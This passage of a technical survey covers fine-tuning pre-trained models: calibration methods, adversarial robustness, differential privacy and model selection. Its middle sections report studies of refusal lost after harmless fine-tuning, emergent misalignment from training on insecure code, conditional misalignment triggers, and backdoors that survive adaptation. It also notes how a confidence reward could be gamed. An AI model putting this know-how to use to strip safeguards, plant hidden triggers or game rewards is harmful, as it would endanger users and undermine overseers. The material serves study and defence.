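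| Training method | ARC-Easy (ID): ECE | ARC-Challenge: ECE | CommonsenseQA: ECE | ARC-Challenge: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.065 | 0.183 | 0.254 | 79.8% |
| Label smoothing | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.218 | 76.2% |
| Focal loss | 0.043 | 0.163 | 0.195 | 77.0% |
| Mixup | 0.062 | 0.179 | 0.238 | 78.5% |
| Evidential with information bottleneck | 0.025 | 0.111 | 0.161 | 79.8% |
| EUA-Cal | 0.017 | 0.093 | 0.125 | 77.6% |

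EUA-Cal halved the ECE on both shifted sets, while label smoothing helped on in-distribution data but not on the harder questions. EUA-Cal's ECE under shift was still at least five times its in-distribution ECE, and it lost about two points of accuracy on ARC-Challenge. The evidential method kept its accuracy there, and its ECE was only slightly higher than EUA-Cal's.

The choice of anchor affects calibration. In fine-tuning on ARC-Challenge, ECE was 0.036 with the early anchor, 0.097 with a later model as the anchor, and 0.172 with plain cross-entropy. The method also reduced ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.096 to 0.009 for an image transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, at almost the same accuracy.

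The list of competing methods omits temperature scaling, which could have been fitted to the same validation labels used to select the anchor. This could matter a lot on ID data. In the CIFAR-10 test mentioned above, a version of focal loss had an ECE of 0.013, against 0.045 for cross-entropy. Temperature scaling reduced these to 0.009 and 0.012. Stopping training early is another option that takes little compute. On SciQ, the early Llama model was nearly as well calibrated as the final EUA-Cal model (0.028 against 0.022), and its accuracy was less than a point lower.

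EUA-Cal requires a preliminary training run, but it computes the early model's predictions only once and doesn't slow the finished model. The prompt-tuning losses described earlier also add no computation when the model is in use.

### Rewards for accurate stated confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a language model to state its confidence accurately if the reward includes a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model gives an answer and a confidence $c$, and a program checks the answer. Let $z$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A reward of $z$ alone ignores the stated confidence. A reward based on the Brier score is

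$$R = z - (z - c)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, where the reward averages $p^2$. For an answer that is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average and stating 1.0 earns 0.40. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

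The first term is essential because, with the penalty alone, the model could earn the maximum reward of zero by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. An answer with a 70% chance of being right, given with 70% confidence, would earn −0.21 on average. The log score has a similar problem even with the first term included. An answer with a 20% chance of being right, given with 20% confidence, earns −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with a confidence of 0 earns zero. Developers who use the log score therefore need to give it a smaller weight or limit the penalty.

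This reward works against the bias towards confident answers that Leng and colleagues found in reward models. It is one of the more demanding options because it requires questions with checkable answers and a full reinforcement learning run. The argument above also covers only the best possible behaviour on the training questions, so a model could learn which kinds of question it usually gets right in training and still misjudge its accuracy on other kinds.

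### What each method needs

| Method | Labels beyond the training data | Access | Extra computation in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | A few hundred cases | Logits | Almost none |
| BaseCal-ReEval | None | Base model | One pass through the base model |
| BaseCal-Proj | None, but some questions | Features of both models and the base output layer | One linear map and an output layer |
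| Split conformal prediction | About a hundred cases or more | Probabilities | Almost none |
| Ensemble | None | Weights | One pass per model |
| Bayesian LoRA | None | Weights and gradients | Several passes, or gradients |
| EUA-Cal | A validation set | Weights, during training | None |
| Scoring-rule reward | Checkable answers | Weights, during training | A few more words per answer |

If labelled cases from the new setting are available, temperature scaling is the first choice, because it takes little compute and can be applied after any of the training methods. Someone who has no such labels but has the base model can use BaseCal. Among the image methods, ensembles have the best evidence under strong shift, but they take a lot of compute, and the evidence comes from networks trained from scratch.

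### Why a lower ECE can lead to worse decisions

A model with a lower ECE can lead to worse decisions. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have a 2% risk of a disease and half have a 30% risk. Under the earlier decision rule, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 9, so doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 10%. One model predicts 8% for the first group and 50% for the second. Its ECE is 0.13, but both predictions fall on the correct side of the threshold, and the expected loss per patient is 0.44. Another model predicts 16% for everyone. Its ECE is zero, but doctors who follow it also treat the low-risk half, which raises the expected loss to 0.84.

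Real methods can differ in the same way. Dao and colleagues compared two ways of building uncertainty into small transformers on CIFAR-10. SGPA had a lower ECE than their own method, DIRECTOR (0.019 vs. 0.052), but it classified fewer images correctly (75.6% vs. 84.7%) and had a worse Brier score (0.340 vs. 0.225). When the models could abstain, 8.4% of SGPA's accepted answers were wrong, averaged over all levels of coverage, compared with 3.5% of DIRECTOR's.

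Abstention becomes less useful under shift. Lehmann and colleagues found that rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions improved accuracy less and less as the cloud thickened, and concluded that abstention cannot compensate for confident errors. Part of this decline was unavoidable, because only 15% of predictions were right under the heaviest cloud. Even if all of the rejected 10% had been wrong, accuracy would have risen only to 16.7%.

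Their other measure uses every level of coverage and subtracts the error of an ideal ranking, so zero is perfect. It rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under medium cloud and 0.201 under the heaviest cloud. At the average accuracies they report, a random ranking would score about 0.15, 0.37 and 0.28. Ranking by confidence therefore closed roughly three quarters of the gap between a random and an ideal ranking on clean images, half under medium cloud and 30% under the heaviest. The confidences still helped somewhat in choosing which predictions to reject, even though they were far too high.

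## What does adaptation do to security and safeguards?

A model that copes well with natural shifts, such as cloud in satellite images, may still fail when an attacker makes a tiny change, because the attacker picks the one most likely to cause a mistake. Adapting a model can weaken the safeguards its developers trained into it, carry over a fault that someone planted in the original, or expose the private data used for fine-tuning.

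### Small changes chosen to cause errors

Adversarial robustness is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has changed, within a fixed limit, in order to cause errors. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that gives the highest loss,

$$\max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon \text{ for all } j} L(f(x+\delta), y).$$

With $\epsilon = 1/255$, each colour value can move by at most one of its 256 levels, which nobody would notice.

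Small changes to many features can matter because they add up. Suppose a classifier averages 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.0233 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 1. The average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.0466 against the correct label, which is less than 5% of a feature's standard deviation, accuracy falls to 1%. Random changes of the same size would almost cancel out.

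Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, use a similar model to argue that full fine-tuning relies on weaker features than parameter-efficient methods do. The derivation fails because full fine-tuning in their model just doubles every weight, which changes no prediction. Their experiments are more informative. The researchers fine-tuned an image transformer in seven ways on five datasets and attacked it repeatedly during training, with $\epsilon = 1/255$.

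On Caltech-256, a set of object photographs, four of the methods reached about 90% accuracy within 1,000 updates. Adversarial robustness peaked at about 25% near update 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. The researchers attribute the fall to later training adding features that are predictive but fragile. Stopping at the peak would have preserved robustness but lowered accuracy.

To compare methods, they plotted accuracy against adversarial robustness throughout training, kept the points that no other point beat on both, and measured the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better trade-off.

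| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | Bird species | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit (biases only) | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Compacter (compressed adapters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| IA3 (rescaled features) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Adapters | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
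| Linear probing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and Compacter complex ones. But BitFit was only 0.01 behind Compacter on each of the three harder datasets, while Compacter had less than half of BitFit's area on CIFAR-10. Going by these figures, BitFit is the better default. (The abstract puts Compacter 57.5% above average on Caltech-256, but by the table that is its lead on dog breeds. On Caltech-256 the lead is 24%.)

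The pattern was different under natural shift, where the researchers trained on one visual style from DomainNet and tested on the others. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy, then levelled off and declined only slightly late in training. Full fine-tuning had the highest peak, at 73%, and linear probing the lowest, at 61%, the reverse of what Kumar and colleagues found on DomainNet. Peak figures leave out later losses, but the two studies also used different pre-trained models. A rise in OOD accuracy alongside ID accuracy is still compatible with the loss of effective robustness described earlier.

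All these models were undefended. The most direct defence is adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data. Li and colleagues left this for later work.

### Loss of refusal after harmless training

Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training, and fine-tuning on harmless data can undo this. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary instructions with helpful answers. A separate language model judged whether their replies to harmful requests were unsafe. Before fine-tuning, 6.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 7.3% of Qwen2.5 7B's were unsafe, and the models scored 68.6% and 74.3% on MMLU. The table shows the unsafe reply rates and MMLU scores after training on 100 or 5,000 examples. ASAM is a training method that favors weights around which the loss is flat.

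| Model | Training | Unsafe: 100 | Unsafe: 5,000 | MMLU: 100 | MMLU: 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Full | 75.4% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama | Full with ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 59.6% | 35.9% |
| Llama | LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 68.2% | 65.3% |
| Qwen | Full | 63.6% | 57.9% | 69.7% | 50.6% |
| Qwen | Full with ASAM | 32.7% | 60.3% | 73.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen | LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 74.2% | 71.7% |

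Full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only 25 updates. Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss of safeguards. Versions of the models with this training gave no unsafe replies at first, but after full fine-tuning on 100 examples, between 60% and 86% of their replies were unsafe.

Guo and colleagues describe refusal as far more fragile than other abilities. The Qwen results support this, since MMLU accuracy fell by less than five points after 100 examples. Llama's accuracy fell by nearly 14 points, and after 5,000 examples it was close to chance, so full fine-tuning had damaged much more than refusal. The training settings may have been too aggressive. Earlier work by Kim and colleagues (2025) attributes much of the safety loss in such experiments to this problem. LoRA looks much safer, but the comparison doesn't control for how much each model learned from the new data, so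 its protection may come partly from learning less.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews one explanation for why harmless examples have this effect: safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply. Under this explanation, if every fine-tuning example opens with a helpful answer, the model becomes more likely to open that way for any request, and the rest of the reply continues from there.

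The models were easy to repair, which fits this explanation. Starting the reply with an apology cut one Llama version's rate of unsafe replies from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights, though another version's rate was still 35%. Ten safety examples brought the rate to zero after the runs with 100 examples, and 50 did the same after the longer runs. The models had apparently kept the ability to recognise harmful requests. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same in models that take speech as input.

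Guo and colleagues trace the weaker preference for refusal after fine-tuning to the model's last layers, but one of their tests supports this less than it appears to. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of that preference. Because that state almost completely determines the next word, copying it would have restored the preference wherever in the network the change began.

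Another explanation is that learning the task opposes safety. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that the gradients for safety and for the task mostly pointed in opposite directions, even for mathematics and code. This conflict seems to worsen the loss of safety but is not necessary for it. When Guo and colleagues chose the 100 examples with the least conflict, 54% of one Llama version's replies were still unsafe, compared with 83% for random examples. With a second measure of conflict, the benefit was smaller, and for one version the selected examples did more harm than random ones.

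### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly in ways that its training data never showed. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as dangerous advice or praise for Nazi ideology, about 20% of the time. The original model gave none. For a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

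This broad misalignment differs from loss of refusal. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, whereas models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. Training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment either, and the effect seemed to disappear when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for teaching purposes. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the intent implied by the examples matters, as well as their content.

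One proposed mechanism is that a single internal feature drives many kinds of bad behaviour, so training that strengthens it for one task makes it stronger in all of them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by finding a small set of directions of this kind in the model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the features throughout training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without fine-tuning raised it to as much as 45.4%.

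Researchers still disagree about how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment by narrow training, but found it very sensitive to details of the data. Training on a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but differences in answer length explained most of the apparent improvement. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the reason for the broad generalisation as an open question.

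### Defences during training and their costs

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences applied while fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples from code, law, medicine and security. The first two columns below give each defence's average results across these four subjects. The other columns show how much each defence reduces performance on two harmless tasks, arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped and school mathematics, which a smaller model learned by reinforcement learning.

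| Defence | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Swapped arithmetic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| Penalty on changed outputs | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| Penalty on changed features | 18.8% | 17.8% | 29.4% | – |
| Steering with an "evil" direction | 0.8% | 4.1% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| "Evil" instruction in training | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
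| 5% random harmless data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 28.5% | 91.3% |
| 5% selected harmless data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.1% | – |

The output penalty prevented the model from learning the swapped arithmetic at all, because the correct answers differ greatly from the original model's. It did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. The feature penalty, designed to limit forgetting, did not affect misalignment.

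Steering adds a direction associated with evil answers to the model's features during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to shift in that direction. It worked well in supervised training but ruined the reinforcement learning run. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea without adding training examples. The user instructs the model to be evil during training and removes the instruction afterward.

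Mixing in selected harmless data gave the best overall balance. The researchers chose examples that misaligned models predicted much worse than the aligned one, and left out refusals, which had made the model less coherent. The method adds 5% to the training data and requires scoring the candidates once. Most of these figures come from single runs.

However, a model that rarely gives misaligned answers to standard questions can still give them often when prompts resemble its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were when the prompt asked for answers formatted as Python code. Models trained on insecure code kept a similar weakness after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations,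 and inoculation prompting also left one. Even the model trained on insecure code requested for teaching, which had looked safe, gave misaligned answers when prompts resembled its training data.

Retesting after fine-tuning therefore needs prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, and more than one score. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) averages refusal rates over seven benchmarks but counts refusals of harmless requests separately, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an overall score would have missed a clear change concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. That study also compares two samples from the same model to see how much of an apparent change is noise.

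If the retest finds damage, some methods listed by Seth and colleagues can patch the weights in seconds, but they require reference versions of the model with and without safety training. Constrained retraining takes hours and requires the original fine-tuning data. *RefusalGuard* (2026) constrains only the features related to refusal. When models were trained on school mathematics, it preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA, with competitive accuracy on the task.

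### Triggers inherited from a downloaded model

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Someone who publishes a pre-trained model can plant one, and the person who adapts the model may never notice it, because the model works normally without the trigger.

Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. The new examples don't contain the trigger, so their gradients may barely change how the model responds to it, just as training left unfamiliar directions unchanged in the linear models described earlier. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on an unrelated news task. The backdoored model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, and a model fine-tuned from a clean original reached 91.68%, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor.

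Whether a backdoor persists depends on its design and on the later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes one kind that survived 99% to 100% of the time. Updating the whole model without any data from its earlier task reduced this to 67%, but accuracy on that task fell to 81%. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor's effect, but some remained even after reinforcement learning.

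Testing a downloaded model before adapting it is not enough either. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) studies backdoors in image models that stay dormant until someone fine-tunes the model. Such a model can pass the first test, so it needs testing again after adaptation, and an unknown trigger can escape both tests. The model's source therefore matters as much as its test results.

### Private examples and differential privacy

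Fine-tuning on a small, sensitive dataset can make a model memorise individual records, which an attacker might then extract, as Tran, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) warn in *An exponential mechanism based on quadratic approximations for fine-tuning machine learning models*. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. Let $M$ be a randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one record. The standard definition, given in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), requires for every set $S$ of possible results that

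$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(D') \in S) + \delta.$$

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the data. Ignoring the small allowance $\delta$, seeing the model can raise this to at most 73% if $\varepsilon = 1$. If $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit is 99.97%, so the guarantee is very weak, although real attacks may achieve much less. The guarantee also doesn't cover facts that many records share, and it covers a patient with several records only if those records are treated as one.

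The usual training method, DP-SGD, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of each example in a batch separately.
2. Clip each gradient: if it is longer than a limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
3. Add the gradients together, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate, and divide by the batch size before updating the weights.
4. Account for the privacy lost over all updates, and choose $\sigma$ so that the total stays within the chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

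Clipping limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides that contribution. Larger batches help because they spread the same noise over more examples. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) gives a batch size of about 500,000 for VaultGemma, a language model pre-trained with differential privacy.

Training fewer parameters should also help, since fewer coordinates receive noise. With $C = \sigma = 1$ and a batch of 1,000, the noise in each update has a length of about 84 for seven billion weights and 0.26 for 65,536 LoRA weights, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. Yet *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) found that full fine-tuning and LoRA both offered good trade-offs, while prefix-tuning, a relative of prompt tuning, lost much of its usefulness. Most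 of the noise in full fine-tuning presumably falls in directions that hardly affect the output. Even so, private fine-tuning often performs substantially worse than ordinary fine-tuning, according to *DP-SelFT* (2026).

Clipping can also make a model overconfident. The earlier two-class model, which gets 90% of its training examples right, settles at a confidence $p$ of 0.9, where the correct examples, which push the logits up with strength $1-p$, balance the mistakes, which push them down with strength $p$. If clipping limits each push to at most 0.5, the balance becomes $0.9(1-p) = 0.1 \times 0.5$, and confidence rises to 0.94. But noise and clipping also make it harder to memorise the training set, which should reduce overconfidence on new examples, so the net effect on a given model has to be measured.

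Temperature scaling can correct miscalibration after a model has been fine-tuned with differential privacy. If the temperature is fitted on public data, the privacy guarantee still holds, because calculations that don't use the private data again can't weaken it. Fitting the temperature on private records uses some of the privacy budget.

### Defences against shift that also help against attack

Methods that only correct confidence offer little protection against attacks. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class, so an input that caused an error before scaling still causes one afterward. Conformal prediction loses its guarantee because inputs an attacker chooses are not exchangeable with the calibration cases.

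Staying close to the pre-trained model helps only if that model is safe. The output penalty greatly reduced broad misalignment, but if the original model contains a backdoor, the penalty would tend to preserve it. Averaging the new weights with the original ones would tend to do the same. Training fewer parameters also has this limitation, although BitFit gave a better trade-off than full fine-tuning against altered images, and LoRA slowed the loss of refusal.

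Better data can help with both distribution shift and safety, but only for problems that someone has anticipated. Balancing the groups in the training data can stop a classifier from relying on chest drains, and adding a few safety examples can restore a model's refusal of harmful requests. Neither method would remove an unknown backdoor trigger from the downloaded weights. Differential privacy would not remove it either, because it only limits what the model learns from each new record.

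## How should an adapted model be chosen and tested before it is relied on?

Choosing a better pre-trained model can raise accuracy on shifted data far more than choosing a better training algorithm. But it is hard to tell which model is better for a new setting with few labels, and the model that does best on in-distribution data may not do best there.

### Choosing the pre-trained model

Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, fine-tuned 100 image models, using over 120,000 hours of processor time. For each dataset, they held out one kind of image, such as paintings, for testing and trained on the rest. The table gives out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy for ResNet-50, a standard network with about 26 million weights, and for the best larger model.

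| Dataset | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, best algorithm for shift | Larger model, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.1% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| OfficeHome | 62.7% | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| DomainNet | 58.4% | 59.5% | 77.8% |
| VLCS | 76.4% | 77.5% | 82.2% |

Algorithms designed for distribution shift added one or two points, while the larger models added 6 to 25 points. The larger models were also pre-trained on about ten times as many images, so the table does not separate the effect of model size from that of data. It also does not show whether the algorithms would still help a larger model.

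Across the 100 models, OOD accuracy and calibration both tended to improve with more weights and more pre-training data. The earlier finding that more pre-training images had little consistent effect on calibration was for ID data.

EfficientNets, which came from an automated search for high ImageNet accuracy, were an exception and did worse after fine-tuning than expected from their ImageNet scores. Some newer training recipes also raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by more than five points but often lowered its out-of-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning. Neither weakness showed up on shifted versions of ImageNet, so a pre-trained model's published robustness score may not carry over to a new task.

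Newer medical studies give less support to choosing the largest model. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* trained linear heads on 15 frozen models to classify white blood cells, then tested them on images from other laboratories. Models were scored by macro-F1, which averages over the classes and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Of the three sizes of DinoBloom, a specialised model, the largest scored worst on one set of images and best on another. The small, medium and large versions scored 0.671, 0.553 and 0.552 on the first set, and 0.613, 0.635 and 0.648 on the second.

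Specialised pre-training does not guarantee that a model will perform well on data from a new source. In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) trained small heads on three frozen models to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs from India. All three had an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.985 on the Indian photographs. On photographs from France, MedSigLIP, a general medical model, scored 0.915. EfficientNet-B0, pre-trained on everyday photographs, scored 0.745, and RETFound, pre-trained on 1.6 million retinal images, scored 0.697. MedSigLIP received four times as many pixels per image, which may explain part of its lead.

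Fine-tuning can also change a ranking made with frozen models. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), fine-tuning raised the pathology model Phikon-v2 from 21st to 6th of 23 models in a robustness ranking. If the final model will be fine-tuned, it makes sense to fine-tune a shortlist before choosing.

### Why ID validation can pick the wrong model

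Naganuma and colleagues found that in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy were highly correlated when ID accuracy was high enough, so ID validation data could be used to select nearly the best training settings. But their experiments covered a wide range of accuracies. If all the candidates are almost perfect on ID data, the small differences between them are little help in choosing one.

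In the blood-cell study, for example, the models' in-domain scores were nearly identical, but their macro-F1 on the most shifted target ranged from 0.386 to 0.704. The large DinoBloom scored best in-domain but came tenth of 15 on that target. In eight of the 12 pairs of source and target datasets, the best model on the source was not the best on the target.

Some of this is sampling noise. The in-domain test had about 3,100 images, so an accuracy of 99.5% has a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, and a lead of 0.2 points could easily be chance. More test images would reduce this noise, but only data from another setting can reveal whether a model gained its lead from a cue that fails elsewhere.

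It is therefore better to choose between models using labelled data from a second site, and to keep a third site for the final test. When many models are compared on the same out-of-distribution data, the winner's score is likely to be too high, because part of its lead is luck.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Often the new hospital or region can supply images but no labels. Several methods estimate the model's accuracy from unlabeled images, but each relies on an assumption that cannot be confirmed from those images.

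The simplest method is to use the model's average confidence on the new data as the estimate of its accuracy. This assumes that the model is calibrated on that data. For the fully fine-tuned CLIP model described earlier, whose ECE was 0.219 under shift, the estimate could have been wrong by as much as 22 percentage points.

A confidence threshold can be used to estimate a model's accuracy on new data, even if the model isn't fully calibrated. Suppose a model is right on 90% of labelled in-distribution examples, and 90% of its confidence scores on those examples are above 0.7. If only 75% of its scores on the new data are above 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. This assumes that the share of predictions above the threshold still matches the share that are right, which fails when the model starts making wrong predictions with high confidence.

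A third method trains the same model twice with different random seeds and uses the rate at which the two copies disagree as the estimated error rate. Suppose that a share $q_k$ of many such copies would choose class $k$ for a given input. Two random copies agree with probability

$$\sum_k q_k^2.$$

If a fraction $q_k$ of the copies votes for class $k$, and $k$ is the true class with probability $q_k$, then a random copy is right with probability $\sum_k q_k \cdot q_k$. This is also the probability that two random copies agree. The method therefore assumes that the copies' votes are calibrated. If every copy relies on chest drains, they will agree on the same wrong answers.

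Agreement can still help with ranking when this assumption fails. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), the rank correlation between agreement and true performance was 0.979 on a set of cell images, where the votes were badly calibrated, and 0.926 on ImageNet-R, where they were better calibrated.

A 2026 method called FRAP, from *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, adds a second opinion from a general model such as CLIP:

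1. Adjust CLIP's temperature to match the task model, as described earlier.
2. For each image, average the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Multiply the task model's probability for each class by the averaged one, and add up the products to get a score.
4. On labelled ID data, find the threshold at which the share of scores below it equals the error rate. The share below that threshold on the new data is the estimated error rate.

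For example, suppose the task model gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. The score is 0.75 if CLIP gives "dog" 0.7, but falls to 0.61 if CLIP gives "cat" 0.7 instead. FRAP assumes covariate shift and works best when CLIP's predictions are at least somewhat informative for the task.

The table shows how far the estimates were from the true error rate, in percentage points. The average covers 18 test sets.

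| Method | Average | CIFAR-10, natural shifts | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 | 11.5 | 2.0 |
| Disagreement | 14.9 | 7.0 | 25.1 |
| Thresholded confidence | 8.5 | 12.0 | 10.3 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 | 2.1 | 12.4 |

FRAP had the lowest average error, but it was best on only six of the 18 sets, and the best older method was close, with an average error of 6.7. When the researchers replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.1, still slightly better than thresholded confidence. So CLIP's predictions help, but much of FRAP's performance comes from the task model and the threshold. An estimate that is typically off by six or seven points can indicate a large drop in accuracy, but it cannot show that a model is safe to use.

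Choosing a model without labels can also fail badly. The blood-cell study ranked models by how evenly their predictions were spread over the classes. This picked nearly the best model when all cell types were equally common, but with more skewed proportions, the chosen model scored 0.25 to 0.37 below the best one. No label-free method can detect a change in the relation between images and labels, because the images look the same whatever their labels are.

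### How uncertain a measured ECE is

Even a perfectly calibrated model will have an ECE above zero on a finite sample. Suppose that a bin contains 50 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, and that the model really is right 80% of the time. The standard error of the observed accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057.$$

The average absolute gap between confidence and observed accuracy is about 0.8 times the standard error, or 0.045. ECE ignores the signs of the gaps, so gaps in different bins cannot cancel. With ten bins like this one, or 500 predictions in all, the expected ECE is about 0.045 from chance alone. With 5,000 predictions, it falls to about 0.014.

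Using more bins increases the expected calibration error (ECE) that arises by chance, which is about 0.064 with 20 bins and 500 predictions. Using fewer bins can hide real miscalibration. Suppose a model makes half of its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.7, and 80% of each half are right. Two bins give an ECE of 0.10, but a single bin gives zero because the average confidence, 0.8, matches the overall accuracy.

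To estimate how much of the expected calibration error (ECE) is due to chance, one can repeatedly simulate whether each prediction is correct, using the model's confidence as the probability, and calculate the ECE each time. If the real ECE is no higher than most of the simulated values, the data provide no clear evidence of miscalibration. Reporting average confidence minus accuracy also helps, because it shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident overall.

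Several images from one patient contain less information than the same number of images from different patients. Poyrazer and colleagues therefore resampled patients instead of images when testing differences on the French data, where the disease grades of a patient's two eyes were correlated at 0.84.

A low overall ECE can also hide miscalibration in subgroups. Suppose a model gives every patient's prediction a confidence of 0.8. It is right for 85% of the patients in a group that makes up four fifths of the total, and for 60% of the rest. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the ECE is zero, yet the model is overconfident by 20 points for the smaller group. With 100 test patients from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 5 points, small enough to detect the problem. With 20, it is about 11 points, and the problem could easily be missed.

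Such differences are common in practice. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that even in models that were robust on average, features such as staining outweighed the biology for some samples. In the retinopathy study's severity-grading task, two of the three models had an F1 score of zero for mild disease in the French photographs.

### Satellite images with frozen models

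The satellite experiments by Lehmann and colleagues show that calibration on a standard benchmark can be a poor guide to calibration under other conditions. On clean images, models pre-trained on satellite or aerial data had an average accuracy of 84.7% and an ECE of 0.034, compared with 83.9% and 0.038 for general image models. Under medium cloud, as described earlier, the satellite models were much worse calibrated. The researchers also reviewed 152 papers on satellite models and found none that reported a calibration measure.

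Under medium cloud, about 70% of pairs of the 16 models kept their original order by accuracy, but only about 54% kept their original order by ECE, where chance would give 50%. The best choice also depended on the type of shift, since the model with the lowest ECE under cloud was only average under motion blur.

Corrupting the images changed the satellite models' features less than the other models' features, and the satellite models' confidence responded less to the changes that did occur. This may explain their overconfidence, but the two groups also differed in architecture, size and training method.

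The researchers trained only heads on frozen features, so their results don't show whether full fine-tuning would improve calibration under shift. They cite a separate benchmark, EarthShift, in which out-of-distribution accuracy was similar across fine-tuning strategies, but EarthShift did not measure calibration.

### Mammograms with full fine-tuning

A study of breast X-rays shows that full fine-tuning does not remove the problem. In *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, Gabbualoy, Phasukkit and Tungjitkusolmun (2026) fine-tuned five models on American images, using three random seeds for each. ResNet-50 had the highest in-distribution AUROC, at 0.867, ahead of two models pre-trained on mammograms (0.847 and 0.846).

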